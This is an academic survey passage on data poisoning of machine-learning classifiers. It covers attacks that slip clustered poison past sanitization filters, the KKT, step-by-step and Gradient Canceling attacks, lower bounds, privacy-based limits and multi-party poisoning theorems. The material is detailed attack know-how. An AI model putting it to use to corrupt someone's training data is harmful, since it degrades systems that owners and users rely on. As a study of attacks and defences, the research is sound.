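Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, limited the attacker to a more realistic amount of poisoned data, at most ε_d = 3%, and tested each attack against five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters with estimated centres. The other three discarded points far from their nearest neighbours, points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and points far from the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter removed 5% of each class.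 None of the existing attacks they tested got past these defences.

Poison can get past data filters if it is placed in tight clusters. A nearest-neighbour filter with k = 5 would flag a lone point far from all honest data, but it accepts the point if several near-copies surround it. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the poisoned points, which lowers their loss and helps them pass a filter that rejects high-loss points.

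Clustering need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, two distinct poisoned locations, one per class, can produce any model that a more scattered attack can, provided that the filter's allowed region is fixed and convex for each class. For the support vector machine, the reason is easy to see. A poisoned point that violates the margin pulls on the weights with force yx, so several such points of one class pull exactly as hard as the same number of copies of their average. The average lies in the allowed region because the region is convex. Points outside the margin exert no pull, so the attacker can leave them out. (The theorem allows fractional copies, and adding a little noise stops the owner from simply deleting duplicates.)

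Clustering the poisoned points doesn't get them past the sphere and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves the class centres. Instead, the attacker constrains the points to satisfy the filter's rules. One way is to follow the hypergradient and move each point back into the allowed region after every step. A faster method first chooses "decoy" weights with high test error and low training loss, then looks for two allowed points that make those weights optimal for training. Knowing roughly what the poisoned model will be, the attacker can also require each poisoned point to have low loss under it, so an owner who discards badly fitted points will keep the poison.

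The best attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data, whichever of the five filters the owner used, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The decoy method took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, while the hypergradient method took 286 minutes. A hypergradient attack without clustering or the other refinements never raised error above 10%. On the digits, the improved hypergradient attack had no appreciable effect at this dose, as expected from the earlier certificates.

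The known damage on film reviews with 3% poisoning rose from 23% to 29% in about a year and a half, though the filters also differed. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters. A poisoned review in these experiments is a list of word counts, and a human reader might well notice that no sensible text would produce it.

The attacker may not know which filter the owner uses. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* addresses this by giving the attacker two objectives, raising prediction error and keeping the risk of detection low, and varying the balance between them. The attacker knows the training data and the model but computes the poison as if there were no defence. The paper argues that such an attacker may control a large share of the data, for example through many identical sensors with the same security flaw. With a larger share, the attacker needs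 to change each point less, which makes the changes less conspicuous.

These attacks got past the existing defences for regression, and in some cases the defended model was worse than an unprotected one. Many of those defences also require the owner to know in advance what share of the data is poisoned, and a wrong guess can harm the model even when the data are clean.

The paper's own defence, BayesClean, doesn't require such a guess. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a variance with each prediction, and rejects points according to where they fall within that variance. It outperformed earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and used a substantial number of poisoned points. But the attacker in this threat model doesn't know the defence, so the comparison can't show how BayesClean would do against an attacker who planned for it, as Koh and colleagues' attacker does.

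### Stronger penalties and random noise

An owner can also try to limit the influence of every point instead of removing suspicious ones. A larger penalty ρ on the weights seems to do this. If no example's loss has a gradient longer than G, adding k poisoned points moves the trained weights by at most kG/(2ρ), because the points add at most kG to the total gradient, while the penalty's gradient changes by 2ρ for each unit the weights move.

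This limit holds for the weights but not for the errors. By the same argument, n honest points can produce weights no longer than nG/(2ρ). Doubling ρ halves both limits, so the poison may be just as large relative to the honest signal as before. The decisions of a classifier without an offset depend only on the direction of its weights, which a stronger penalty need not protect.

Koh and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can make the owner more vulnerable. A flexible model can fit a small cluster of poison without changing its other predictions, whereas a heavily penalised model may have to fit honest points less well. The effect also depends on how the owner sets the penalty. Costa and colleagues describe 2021 experiments by Carnerero-Cano and others in which the learner raised the penalty as the number of poisoned points grew. This counteracted some of the instability but pushed the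 weights towards zero.

Differential privacy limits the effect of poisoning on outcomes instead of weights. A differentially private learner adds random noise to training so that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy parameter unrelated to ε_d. Changing k examples can therefore multiply it by at most e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to show that if the attacker's expected cost is J on clean data and costs are never negative, poisoning k examples can't bring it below e^(−kε)·J. Cutting the expected cost by a factor of τ takes at least (ln τ)/ε poisoned examples.

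The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Suppose that a private learner with ε = 0.1 has a 1% chance of misclassifying some input when trained on clean data. Ten poisoned examples can raise this to at most 2.7%, but with 47 the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Adding clean data doesn't help if ε stays the same, so in a training set of a million examples, poisoning about 0.005% is enough to remove the guarantee. Ma, Zhu and Hsu also built attacks on two standard kinds of private learner and found them effective once the attacker could poison enough examples.

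### Why some data resist

The digits and the film reviews had the same kind of classifier and similar filters, yet one task barely suffered and the other did badly. The min-max bound suggests why. Let θ_c be the model trained on clean data, and ignore the penalty on the weights. Since U(θ) is a valid ceiling for any θ, the average loss on honest data after any attack is at most

L_c(θ_c) + ε_d · (highest loss of any allowed point under θ_c).

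The first term is small if the two classes are far apart and each is compact. The second depends on how far the allowed region extends onto the wrong side of the clean boundary. Suppose the hinge loss is zero on all honest points and the filter admits no point with a score y(w·x) below −1. The highest possible loss is then 2, and at ε_d = 3% the average honest loss can't exceed 0.06. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the attack can make the model misclassify at most 6% of the honest training points. If the filter admits scores down to −20, the same calculation gives a bound of 63%, which is too loose to be useful.

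In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) characterise optimal attacks when each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They prove that linear learners can resist poisoning without further defence if the classes are well separated, the variance within each class is low and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. The same three properties largely explain why the best known attacks succeed on some benchmark datasets and fail on others. All three depend on the features the owner computes from the raw data, so the same photographs or emails can be easy to poison in one representation and hard in another.

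## Steering a learner to a chosen model and the share of data it takes

In Koh and colleagues' fast "decoy" attack, the attacker first chose the weights that the trained model should end up with, then looked for poisoned points to produce them. This order removes the hardest part of the two-level problem, which is working out what model the learner would return for every candidate dataset. Once the model is chosen, the attacker knows the gradient of every clean example at that model, and these gradients add up to one constant vector. With a convex loss, training returns the chosen model if the poisoned points' gradients add up to the exact opposite of that vector. The attacker can check this without retraining or computing an inverse Hessian.

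Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that attacks without a target can move a model's parameters a long way in fairly harmless directions. They compared TGDA, the attack that alternates steps by attacker and learner, with GradPC, a 2020 method that overwrites a model's parameters directly, without poisoned data or retraining. On MNIST, TGDA changed a logistic regression's weights by 2.45 times their original size and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. GradPC changed them by at most their original size and lowered accuracy by 70.9 points.

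### Choosing the target

A good target model makes the mistakes the attacker wants but has a low loss on the clean data. The learner picks the model with the lowest total loss, and a few poisoned points can't outweigh a large loss on thousands of clean ones.

Koh and colleagues generate target models by selecting test points according to their loss under the clean model, flipping the labels, adding several copies of each point to the clean data and training on the result. A target model should do badly on the test set because it has learned some wrong labels. Its average loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's by at most the ratio of added copies to clean points, times the clean model's average loss on those copies. On the Enron spam data, they tried 99 combinations of loss threshold and number of copies. They dropped every candidate for which another had both higher test error and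 lower training loss, then attacked with each of the remaining 48.

An attack can be useful without reaching its target model. In some cases, aiming for an unattainable model with very high error did more damage than exactly reaching one with modest error.

### The KKT attack

Write g for the total gradient of the clean data and the penalty at the target weights w. For a support vector machine, a poisoned point x with label y has the gradient −yx if it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side. With k₊ copies of a positive point x₊ and k₋ copies of a negative point x₋, the attacker therefore minimises

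‖g − k₊x₊ + k₋x₋‖²,

subject to the filter's rules and to both points having a score of at most 1, so that they pull on the weights at all. If this reaches zero, w satisfies the KKT conditions and training returns it. For fixed k₊ and k₋ the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best two points. Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes and kept the best.

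Two locations are enough because of the theorem in the last section, which lets the attacker of a support vector machine replace each class's points with copies of their average. In logistic regression, a point with score t pulls with a strength of 1/(1 + eᵗ), which differs from point to point, so the attacker uses an average weighted by strength. Because the logarithm of the strength is a concave function of the score, a copy at this weighted average pulls at least as strongly as the original points did on average. The attacker therefore never needs more copies than there were original points. For example, suppose two positive points have scores of −1 and 3, and hence strengths of 0.73 and 0.05. Their weighted average has a score of −0.76 and a strength of 0.68, so 1.14 copies of it replace both points.

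With the filter's limits fixed in advance, this attack raised the error on Enron to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for the hypergradient attack. It also raised the error to 27.8% on the IMDB film reviews, where the hypergradient attack was too slow to run.

The method has three practical weaknesses. The attacker must choose the number of poisoned points in advance, the number of ways to divide them grows quickly with the number of classes, and for logistic regression the search for the two points is no longer convex.

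### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, avoid having to fix the number of points. Their attacker repeats three steps:

1. Train on the clean data plus the poisoned points collected so far. Call the result θₜ.
2. Find the allowed point (x, y) at which the loss of θₜ exceeds the loss of the target θ* by the most.
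3. Add that point to the poison, and stop once this largest difference is small enough.

The largest difference in step 2 also measures the distance between the current model and the target. If it is tiny, the current model does almost as well as the target on every possible input. Suya and colleagues prove that, for the hinge loss, the two models' weights must then be close too.

For example, suppose a dataset holds the numbers from 1 to 100, and an attacker wants to raise its mean from 50.5 to 60. The owner accepts only numbers between 0 and 100. The loss is squared distance, so the loss at a point x is higher under the current mean than under the target by (50.5 − x)² − (60 − x)². This difference is largest at x = 100, so the attacker adds 100, recomputes the mean, and finds that 100 is again the best choice. After 23 additions the mean is 59.8, and after 24 it is 60.1.

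The proof of convergence treats the attack as an online learning game, as the min-max certificate in the last section did. In every round, the learner uses the "follow the leader" strategy and plays the model with the lowest total loss on everything seen so far, which is what retraining does. The clean data are the first round, and each poisoned point adds another.

By the definition of regret, the learner's accumulated loss exceeds that of any fixed model, including the target, by at most the regret, α(T), after T poisoned points. In the first round the target is behind. If J is the training objective on the clean data and θ_c the clean model, it is behind by J(θ*) − J(θ_c). In each later round the learner loses ground to the target by the largest difference from step 2, because the attacker chose the point that way. Adding these up and dividing by T gives

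smallest difference in T rounds ≤ [α(T) + J(θ*) − J(θ_c)] / (γT).

The constant γ is positive for any target that some training set can produce, and corrects for the penalty on large parameters.

The bound is useful only if the regret grows more slowly than T, and here it grows like log T. Suya and colleagues' learner minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, so the total penalty grows with the data and the effect of the jth point on the model shrinks roughly like 1/j. Adding up these effects gives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. The argument needs a convex loss with bounded gradients and a strongly convex penalty. It guarantees that at least one of the T intermediate models, not necessarily the last, is close to the target.

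### A lower bound on the number of points

The same comparison of losses limits how few points any attack can use. To be the result of training, the target must have a total loss no higher than that of any rival model θ. On the clean data it trails a better rival by J(θ*) − J(θ), and each poisoned point can make up only a limited amount. Leaving out the penalty's share of that amount, the number of poisoned points is therefore at least

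[J(θ*) − J(θ)] / [largest value of ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*) at any allowed point].

Every rival model gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker can take the highest. The intermediate models from the attack are convenient rivals because the attacker has already trained them.

For the mean, the rival can be 60 − d for some small positive d. On the 100 honest numbers, the target's total squared error exceeds the rival's by 100·d(19 − d). Each added number can reduce that gap by at most d(80 + d), reached when the number is 100. The gap divided by this maximum reduction approaches 1,900/80 = 23.75 as d shrinks to zero. An attack therefore needs at least 24 numbers to reach a mean of 60, so the attack above was optimal.

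Suya and colleagues computed both numbers for support vector machines on three datasets. For Adult, a set of census records labeled as high or low income, the target model classified everyone in a chosen low-income group as high-income. For the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and the photographs of dogs and fish, the target models had a given overall error.

| Data and target | Clean points | Poisoned points used | Lower bound |
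|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Adult, second group | 15,682 | 2,097 | 1,831 |
| Adult, third group | 15,682 | 2,163 | 1,863 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish, 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 |
| Dogs and fish, 20% error | 1,800 | 89 | 45 |
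| Dogs and fish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 |

On Adult, the attack used at most 16% more points than the bound, so it was close to optimal. On the dogs and fish dataset, it used about twice as many points as the bound, either because it used more points than it needed or because the bound was too low. Suya and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, because the bound peaked midway through the attack.

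The bound applies only to the model that the attack produced, and a different model may do the same harm with less poison. Suya and colleagues showed this by improving the method for generating target models, so that it updates the model while choosing which labels to flip. For the 15% error target on the digits, the target's total loss on clean data fell from 5,428 to 4,642, and the attack needed 3,206 points, well below the table's bound of 4,904 for a model with about the same error rate. An owner can't use such a bound as a guarantee against a 15% error unless it covers every model with an error that high.

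With a well-chosen target, this approach also beat attacks designed to raise the error rate directly. At a ratio of ε_d = 30%, it lowered a support vector machine's accuracy on the digits to 84.3%, while the min-max attack left it at 92.9% even without having to avoid filters. The KKT attack did about as well on overall error for support vector machines but mostly failed for logistic regression. On one group in Adult, it left the classifier 95.8% accurate, while the step-by-step attack reduced accuracy to 0.5% with the same number of points.

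The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, and the attack worked poorly when Suya and colleagues tried it on a small network that separates 1s from 7s, with fixed starting weights and no random batches. The largest loss difference fell sharply, but accuracy on the targeted digit dropped by less than two points, even with about half as many poison points as clean ones.

### When poison can cancel the clean gradient

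Lu and colleagues ask a more basic question, which is whether any poisoned data of a given share could produce a given model. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the clean data at the target weights w, and g(ν) the average gradient of the poison. They call w poisoning reachable at share λ if some allowed poison satisfies

(1 − λ)g(μ) + λg(ν) = 0, or equivalently g(ν) = −g(μ)/ε_d.

The average gradient of the poisoned points must point in the opposite direction to that of the clean points and be 1/ε_d times as large, which is about 33 times at a ratio of 3%. Whether the attack is possible therefore depends on how large a gradient a single example can have.

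In least-squares regression, an attacker can reach any target model with any positive share of poison, provided the owner accepts any input and label. With the loss ½(y − w·x)², an example has the gradient (w·x − y)x. If the attacker puts all the poison at x = g(μ) with the label y = w·x + 1/ε_d, its gradient is −g(μ)/ε_d, as required. The label becomes more extreme as the share shrinks. At a ratio of ε_d = 1%, it differs from the target model's prediction by 100.

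Logistic regression behaves differently. Taking the inner product with w reduces the condition to a single number. A poisoned point with score t = y(w·x) contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ), and t/(1 + eᵗ) never exceeds 0.2785, the cap that also set the size of the teaching sets. The poison must contribute −⟨w, g(μ)⟩/ε_d on average, so the ratio has to satisfy

ε_d ≥ τ = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.2785,

or τ = 0 if the inner product is negative. Below this threshold no data whatsoever can produce w.

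For a two-class model with unrestricted inputs, reaching the threshold τ is also enough if τ is positive. The attacker puts every poisoned point at αg(μ) with the label +1, and the gradients cancel if ε_d·α = 1 + exp(α⟨w, g(μ)⟩). This equation has a solution for α exactly when ε_d ≥ τ. At the threshold, the poisoned points have a score of 1.28, so the target model classifies them correctly and assigns their label a probability of 78%.

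Suppose that the target misclassifies every clean point with a score of −1. Each clean point then contributes 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 to the inner product, and τ = 0.731/0.2785 ≈ 2.63. The attacker needs 263 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, a share of 72%. If the target misclassifies every clean point with a score of only −0.1, each contributes 0.0525, and τ ≈ 0.19, a share of 16%. (For a support vector machine the cap is 1 instead of 0.2785. That is why 100 honest points with a score of −1 required at least 100 poisoned points in the earlier example, on top of those that offset the penalty.)

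This threshold is closely related to Suya and colleagues' lower bound. If the rival model is the target with its weights shrunk very slightly, the ratio in their bound becomes τ times the number of clean points. Their bound can be higher because it also allows other rival models.

### What the threshold does not limit

The two targets just described can make identical mistakes, since dividing w by ten makes the model less confident without changing any decision. As Lu and colleagues point out, τ tends to zero as the weights shrink. A harmless target can also have a high threshold. In their example, three training points lie on a line, with positives at −1 and 1 and a negative at 0. Logistic regression fits odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "positive" everywhere. A target with odds of 4 to 1 makes the same predictions, yet τ is about 0.66. Adding two more positive points, both at 0, is enough to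 produce this target, since there are then four positives to one negative.

The attacker can therefore lower the threshold by choosing a target model with small weights, but then needs more extreme points. Take a classifier with a single weight, and clean data in which the input 1 is labelled +1 and the input −1 is labelled −1. Every negative weight misclassifies both inputs.

| Target weight | Threshold τ | Input of a poisoned point labelled +1 |
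|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | −1.28 |
| −0.1 | 19% | −12.8 |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 |

If the owner rejects all inputs outside the range from −1 to 1, the attacker's best point for any of these targets is −1 with the label +1. At the target weight −s, each such point pulls with strength 1/(1 + eˢ), while each clean point pulls with strength eˢ/(1 + eˢ). The attacker therefore needs eˢ poisoned points for each clean point, a ratio above 100% however small s is. The owner's protection in this example comes from the limit on inputs rather than the threshold for unrestricted inputs.

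### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues find the poison by minimising ½‖g(μ) + ε_d·g(ν)‖² with gradient descent on the poisoned inputs. This attack, Gradient Canceling, extends the KKT attack to any differentiable loss. It starts from a random sample of clean examples, keeps their labels and does not retrain the model during the search.

The attacker uses GradPC to generate several targets, each allowing a larger change to the parameters than the one before, and discards those whose threshold exceeds the available ratio. From the rest, the attacker finds those that Gradient Canceling can nearly reach and keeps the one that does the most damage on validation data. In the main experiments the thresholds were far above 3%, so at that ratio the attack could approach its targets but not reach them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after retraining from scratch.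 TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and "gradient matching" is the method from *Witches' Brew* adapted to indiscriminate attacks.

| Data and model | Loss at the target itself | τ | Gradient Canceling, 3% | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
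| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

When the ratio equalled τ, the attack's damage was within about two points of the target's in every row. But at a ratio of 3%, the attack on the ResNet-18 already did more than half as much damage as the target. An attack below the threshold τ cannot reach the exact target, but it can still do serious harm.

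Less extreme targets made the attack more effective here too. Halving the logistic regression's target weights cut τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the loss at 3% poison from 23 points to 44. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the loss rose from 9.6 points to 12.0.

The MNIST figures in the table come from poisoned images whose pixel values could leave the valid range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the images to the range of the clean data, the loss at 3% fell from about 23 points to 11.3 for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional one. But clipped images are harder to filter out, which helps the attacker. Sever, a defence that removes examples with outlying gradients, reduced the loss for logistic regression from about 23 points to 12.8 when the images were unclipped, but only from 11.3 to 9.7 when they were clipped.

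This fits the loss of less than one point that Engstrom and colleagues measured for Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10 with valid pixels. For real images, the 13.7 points in the table therefore probably overstate this attack's effect.

### Why neural networks get only half of the theorem

For a neural network, the condition on τ is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues derive it from the last layer alone, which is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. But the poison must cancel the clean gradient in every layer, and one set of images may not be able to do that. The construction for logistic regression also assumed that the attacker can place a point anywhere. In a network the attacker chooses pixels, and there may be no image that produces the required features.

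For a neural network, even complete cancellation of the gradient guarantees less than it does for a convex loss. It makes the target a stationary point, but a network has many stationary points, and training from new random weights may end at a different one.

The proven threshold, the ratio below which a target cannot be reached, is also weaker with more than two classes. The cap rises from 0.2785 to about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200, which makes the threshold four to eleven times smaller. Lu and colleagues used the two-class value in their main experiments because it predicted success much better. The τ of 1.29 in the table for the ResNet-18 is therefore a rule of thumb, and the proven minimum is about 0.33.

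### Later refinements

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) applies a target method, Gradient Canceling, to systems that reuse a fixed feature extractor, and treats this attack as the strongest threat in that setting. If the owner trains only a linear classifier on top of the extractor, the theory for linear models applies, with the features in place of the inputs. The attacker still has to find images that produce the right features.

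Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use τ to estimate how hard it is to make a network misclassify a particular test image. They start from a clean network and take a single gradient step towards the wrong label, just large enough to change the prediction. The altered network is the target, and they compute its τ without running any attack. On CIFAR-10 the averages lay between 0.0004 and 0.0034, or about 20 to 170 images in a training set of 50,000. Values this low are plausible because changing one prediction takes only a small change to the weights, and the gradient on the clean data is still close to zero at the altered weights.

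For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that gradient matching induced most often with the one it induced least often. In eight of ten classes, τ was lower for the easier label, as expected. Dogs and horses were exceptions. For dogs, the easier label had a τ of 0.0025 and a success rate of 98%, while the harder one had 0.0010 and 91%. τ also varied between images, often by more than its average. Xu and colleagues call τ a lower bound on the poison needed, but it is a bound only for the one altered network they construct. τ is more useful here as a rough ranking than as a guarantee, because other networks might misclassify the same image and need less poison.

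Two other papers from 2024 consider the whole course of training instead of one final model. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, the attacker can add new points to the batch at every training step, in response to the model's current weights. This brings data poisoning much closer to sending false gradients, but it requires far more access to the learner than adding examples to a dataset once. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* gives the model's owner bounds on the parameters that poisoned training can produce. To test how tight these bounds are, the paper simulates an attacker who alters the inputs at each step to push chosen parameters as far as possible. In one test, the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.02.

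## What k corrupted parties out of m can do to any learning protocol

The attacks described so far depend on details of the learner, such as its loss function or its penalty on large weights. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proves a guarantee for the adversary that holds whatever model a group of hospitals trains, however they combine their updates and whatever defence they add. The attack makes a failure that occasionally occurs in honest training more likely.

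### An adversary with k parties and partial control

In this model, training is a series of messages. In each round, one of the m parties sends the aggregator a training example drawn from its own distribution. A message can also be a batch of examples or a weight update, so the model covers federated learning.

The adversary picks k parties before training starts. It then chooses the distribution of each message they send, based on all earlier messages, but must stay within total variation distance p of the honest distribution. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.) For example, the adversary can send an honest message with probability 1 − p and any message it likes otherwise.

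In (k,p)-poisoning, the adversary corrupts k of the m parties. If p = 1, it fully controls those parties, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. If k = m, it has partial control over every party, which is an older model called p-tampering.

The limit p applies to each message separately. If a party sends 1,000 examples, each drawn from a distribution within distance 0.5 of the honest one, the distribution of the whole batch may be much further from that of an honest batch. An adversary who wants the whole batch to stay close to honest behavior can treat it as a single message, and the theorem still applies.

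### From μ to μ^(1−pk/m)

Let B be any property that the adversary wants the final model to have, such as misclassifying one particular scan or having an error rate above 10%. Let μ be the probability of B when every party is honest. The theorem states that for any protocol, some (k,p)-poisoning attack raises this probability to at least

μ^(1 − pk/m) − ε,

where the adversary can make ε as small as it likes. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the total length of the messages. The attack is online, meaning that it uses only the messages sent so far. Every poisoned example is also one that the party could have sent honestly, so its label is correct if the honest labels are.

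The table shows the guaranteed probability of B, leaving out ε.

| Honest probability of B | A tenth of the parties, p = 0.5 | A tenth of the parties, p = 1 | Half the parties, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 1% | 1.26% | 1.58% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 4 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

The attacker's guarantee depends only on pk/m, so it is the same for full control of half the parties as for half control of all of them. An attacker who fully controls one of eight hospitals can raise a 1% chance of failure to at least 1.8%. Some protocols, such as plain averaging, can be much easier to attack.

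A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two parties each send a bad message with probability 10%, and the model fails only if both do, which happens 1% of the time. An adversary who controls one party can make it always send a bad message. The failure probability then rises to 10%, or 0.01^(1/2), but no higher, because the other party is honest. Now suppose there are m parties, each sends a bad message with probability μ^(1/m), and the model fails only if all of them do. Corrupting k parties leaves m − k honest ones, so the failure probability rises from μ to μ^(1−k/m). So for full corruption, no theorem that covers every protocol can guarantee a higher failure probability than this.

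The 2018 version by Mahloujifar and colleagues states a higher bound, μ + (pk/m)(1 − μ). This bound can't be right, because it would give 50.5% in the two-party example, where the maximum is 10%. The proof in that version supports only the power formula, which the 2019 paper states.

### Simulating the rest of training

The attack uses rejection sampling. When it's a corrupted party's turn, the adversary follows three steps:

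1. Draw a message from the party's honest distribution, then simulate the rest of the protocol as if every party were honest.
2. If the simulated model has property B, send the drawn message and discard the rest of the simulation.
3. Otherwise, draw a new message and try again.

If p is less than 1, the adversary does this with probability p and sends an ordinary honest message the rest of the time.

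The corrupted party then sends each message with probability proportional to the message's honest probability times the chance that B follows it. This is the same distribution the message would have in an honest run in which B occurs.

If the chance of B from the current point is r, the search takes 1/r tries on average, or 100 tries when r is 1%. After some unlucky messages from honest parties, B may be impossible, and the search would never end, so the polynomial-time version stops after a fixed number of tries and sends an honest message. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that a limit of 16·ln(2n/ε)/(ε²μ²) tries per message is enough, where n is the number of messages.

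For 1,000 messages with μ and ε both at 1%, this is about 20 billion tries per message, and each try simulates the rest of a training run. The limit is probably far higher than necessary, but even 100 simulated runs per message would be too many for a large model. The theorem shows that owners can't rely on the attack being computationally intractable, but not that anyone has enough compute to carry it out.

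The adversary also has to simulate the honest parties, which requires samples from all their distributions. A corrupted hospital would need scans like those at the other seven, and the theorem doesn't cover an adversary that has only its own. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing it with cryptography, where security definitions also give the attacker more than it might have in practice. They add that an adversary could learn about the other parties' data over time.

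The adversary needs only the current shared model, from which it can simulate the remaining rounds. It doesn't need to see the honest parties' data or individual updates, so masking each update cryptographically doesn't stop the attack. If the aggregator makes its own random choices, however, the attack's guarantee for a yes-or-no property holds only if the adversary can learn those choices.

### Why the bound holds

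If the adversary corrupts k of the m parties at random, each message has probability k/m of coming from a corrupted party. In p-tampering, the adversary controls each message independently with probability p, but when it corrupts whole parties, it controls either all of a party's messages or none of them. Earlier proofs handled messages one at a time and relied on independence, so they don't carry over to this setting.

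Cryptographers had studied a similar problem in collective coin tossing, where several parties exchange messages to produce one random bit and an adversary wants the bit to be 1. A learning protocol becomes a coin toss if the bit is 1 whenever the model has property B. In 1989, Ben-Or and Linial proved a bound of μ^(1−k/m) for coin tossing, using a complicated induction and an inefficient attack. In 2014, Haitner and Omri showed that rejection sampling achieves the bound for two parties. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the rejection-sampling attack to any number of parties and found a more direct proof.

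Let P(x) be the probability of a complete record x of all the messages when every party follows the protocol. Let P_S(x) be its probability when the adversary chooses the messages in a set S by rejection sampling with no limit on tries.

If S contains every message, the resulting record has the distribution of an honest record conditional on B. Every record that leads to B becomes 1/μ times as likely as before, and no other record occurs.

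For a smaller set S, the ratio P_S(x)/P(x) is a product with one factor for each message in S, and a message's factor is the same in every set that contains it. Suppose S is random and includes each message with probability q. The average of log(P_S(x)/P(x)) is then q times its value when S contains every message, even if the choices are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For a record x that leads to B, the geometric mean of the ratio over the random choice of S is therefore (1/μ)^q.

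The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the average of P_S(x) is at least μ^(−q)·P(x). The records x that lead to B have a total honest probability of μ, so summing this bound over them gives an average probability of B of at least μ^(1−q).

In (k,p)-poisoning, the adversary tampers with a message if its sender is one of the k corrupted parties and an event of probability p also occurs. If the k parties are chosen at random from the m, the adversary tampers with any given message with probability q = pk/m. At least one choice of k parties must work as well for the adversary as the average choice, and the adversary corrupts those parties.

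The choice of which parties to corrupt can matter a lot. Suppose one of two parties alone determines whether the model fails, with a 1% chance of failure. Corrupting that party raises the probability to 100%, while corrupting the other leaves it at 1%. The geometric mean of these two probabilities is 10%, as in the formula, and the arithmetic mean is 50.5%. An adversary who can corrupt only one particular party has no guarantee of raising the probability, but one who picks a party at random does at least as well as the formula on average.

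### Raising an average error

The adversary may want to raise the model's expected error rate instead of the probability of one event. Let f be the final model's error rate, between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance ν across honest runs. The attack now accepts a simulated message with probability equal to the simulated model's error rate. With q = pk/m, the expected error rate becomes at least

E[f^(1+q)] / μ^q ≥ μ + qν/2,

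again leaving out a small ε. If f is always 0 or 1, the left-hand side reduces to μ^(1−q).

The adversary's gain depends on how much the error varies between honest runs. Suppose honest training gives an error rate of 5% half the time and 15% the other half. An adversary who controls half the parties can raise the average from 10% to at least 10.9%. If the honest error rates are 9.5% and 10.5% instead, the guaranteed gain is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If every possible honest record leads to the same error rate, an adversary who sends only messages that honest parties could send can't change it.

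A model trained on a lot of data may have almost the same overall error rate in every training run but classify a few borderline inputs differently between runs. The theorem's guarantee is stronger for an adversary who targets one of those inputs than for one who targets the overall error rate.

### The precursor: p-tampering

In 1985, Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise, in which each training example falls into the adversary's hands with independent probability p and the adversary can replace it with anything. In p-tampering, the replacement must also have a correct label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, gave a polynomial-time attack that raises the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at least

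pν / (1 − p + pμ),

less a small error. For a yes-or-no outcome, ν = μ(1 − μ), so the probability rises from μ to μ/(1 − p + pμ). At p = 50%, a 1% failure becomes a 1.98% failure. The later multi-party theorem gives 10% in the same setting, and its guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes is never lower.

The 2017 paper also considers a weaker adversary who can only discard an example and take a fresh draw from the same distribution. With p = 50%, this adversary raises a 1% chance of failure to 1.49%. The adversary needs about (1 + p)n genuine examples to produce a training set of n, so someone who collects data could carry out the attack just by leaving some out.

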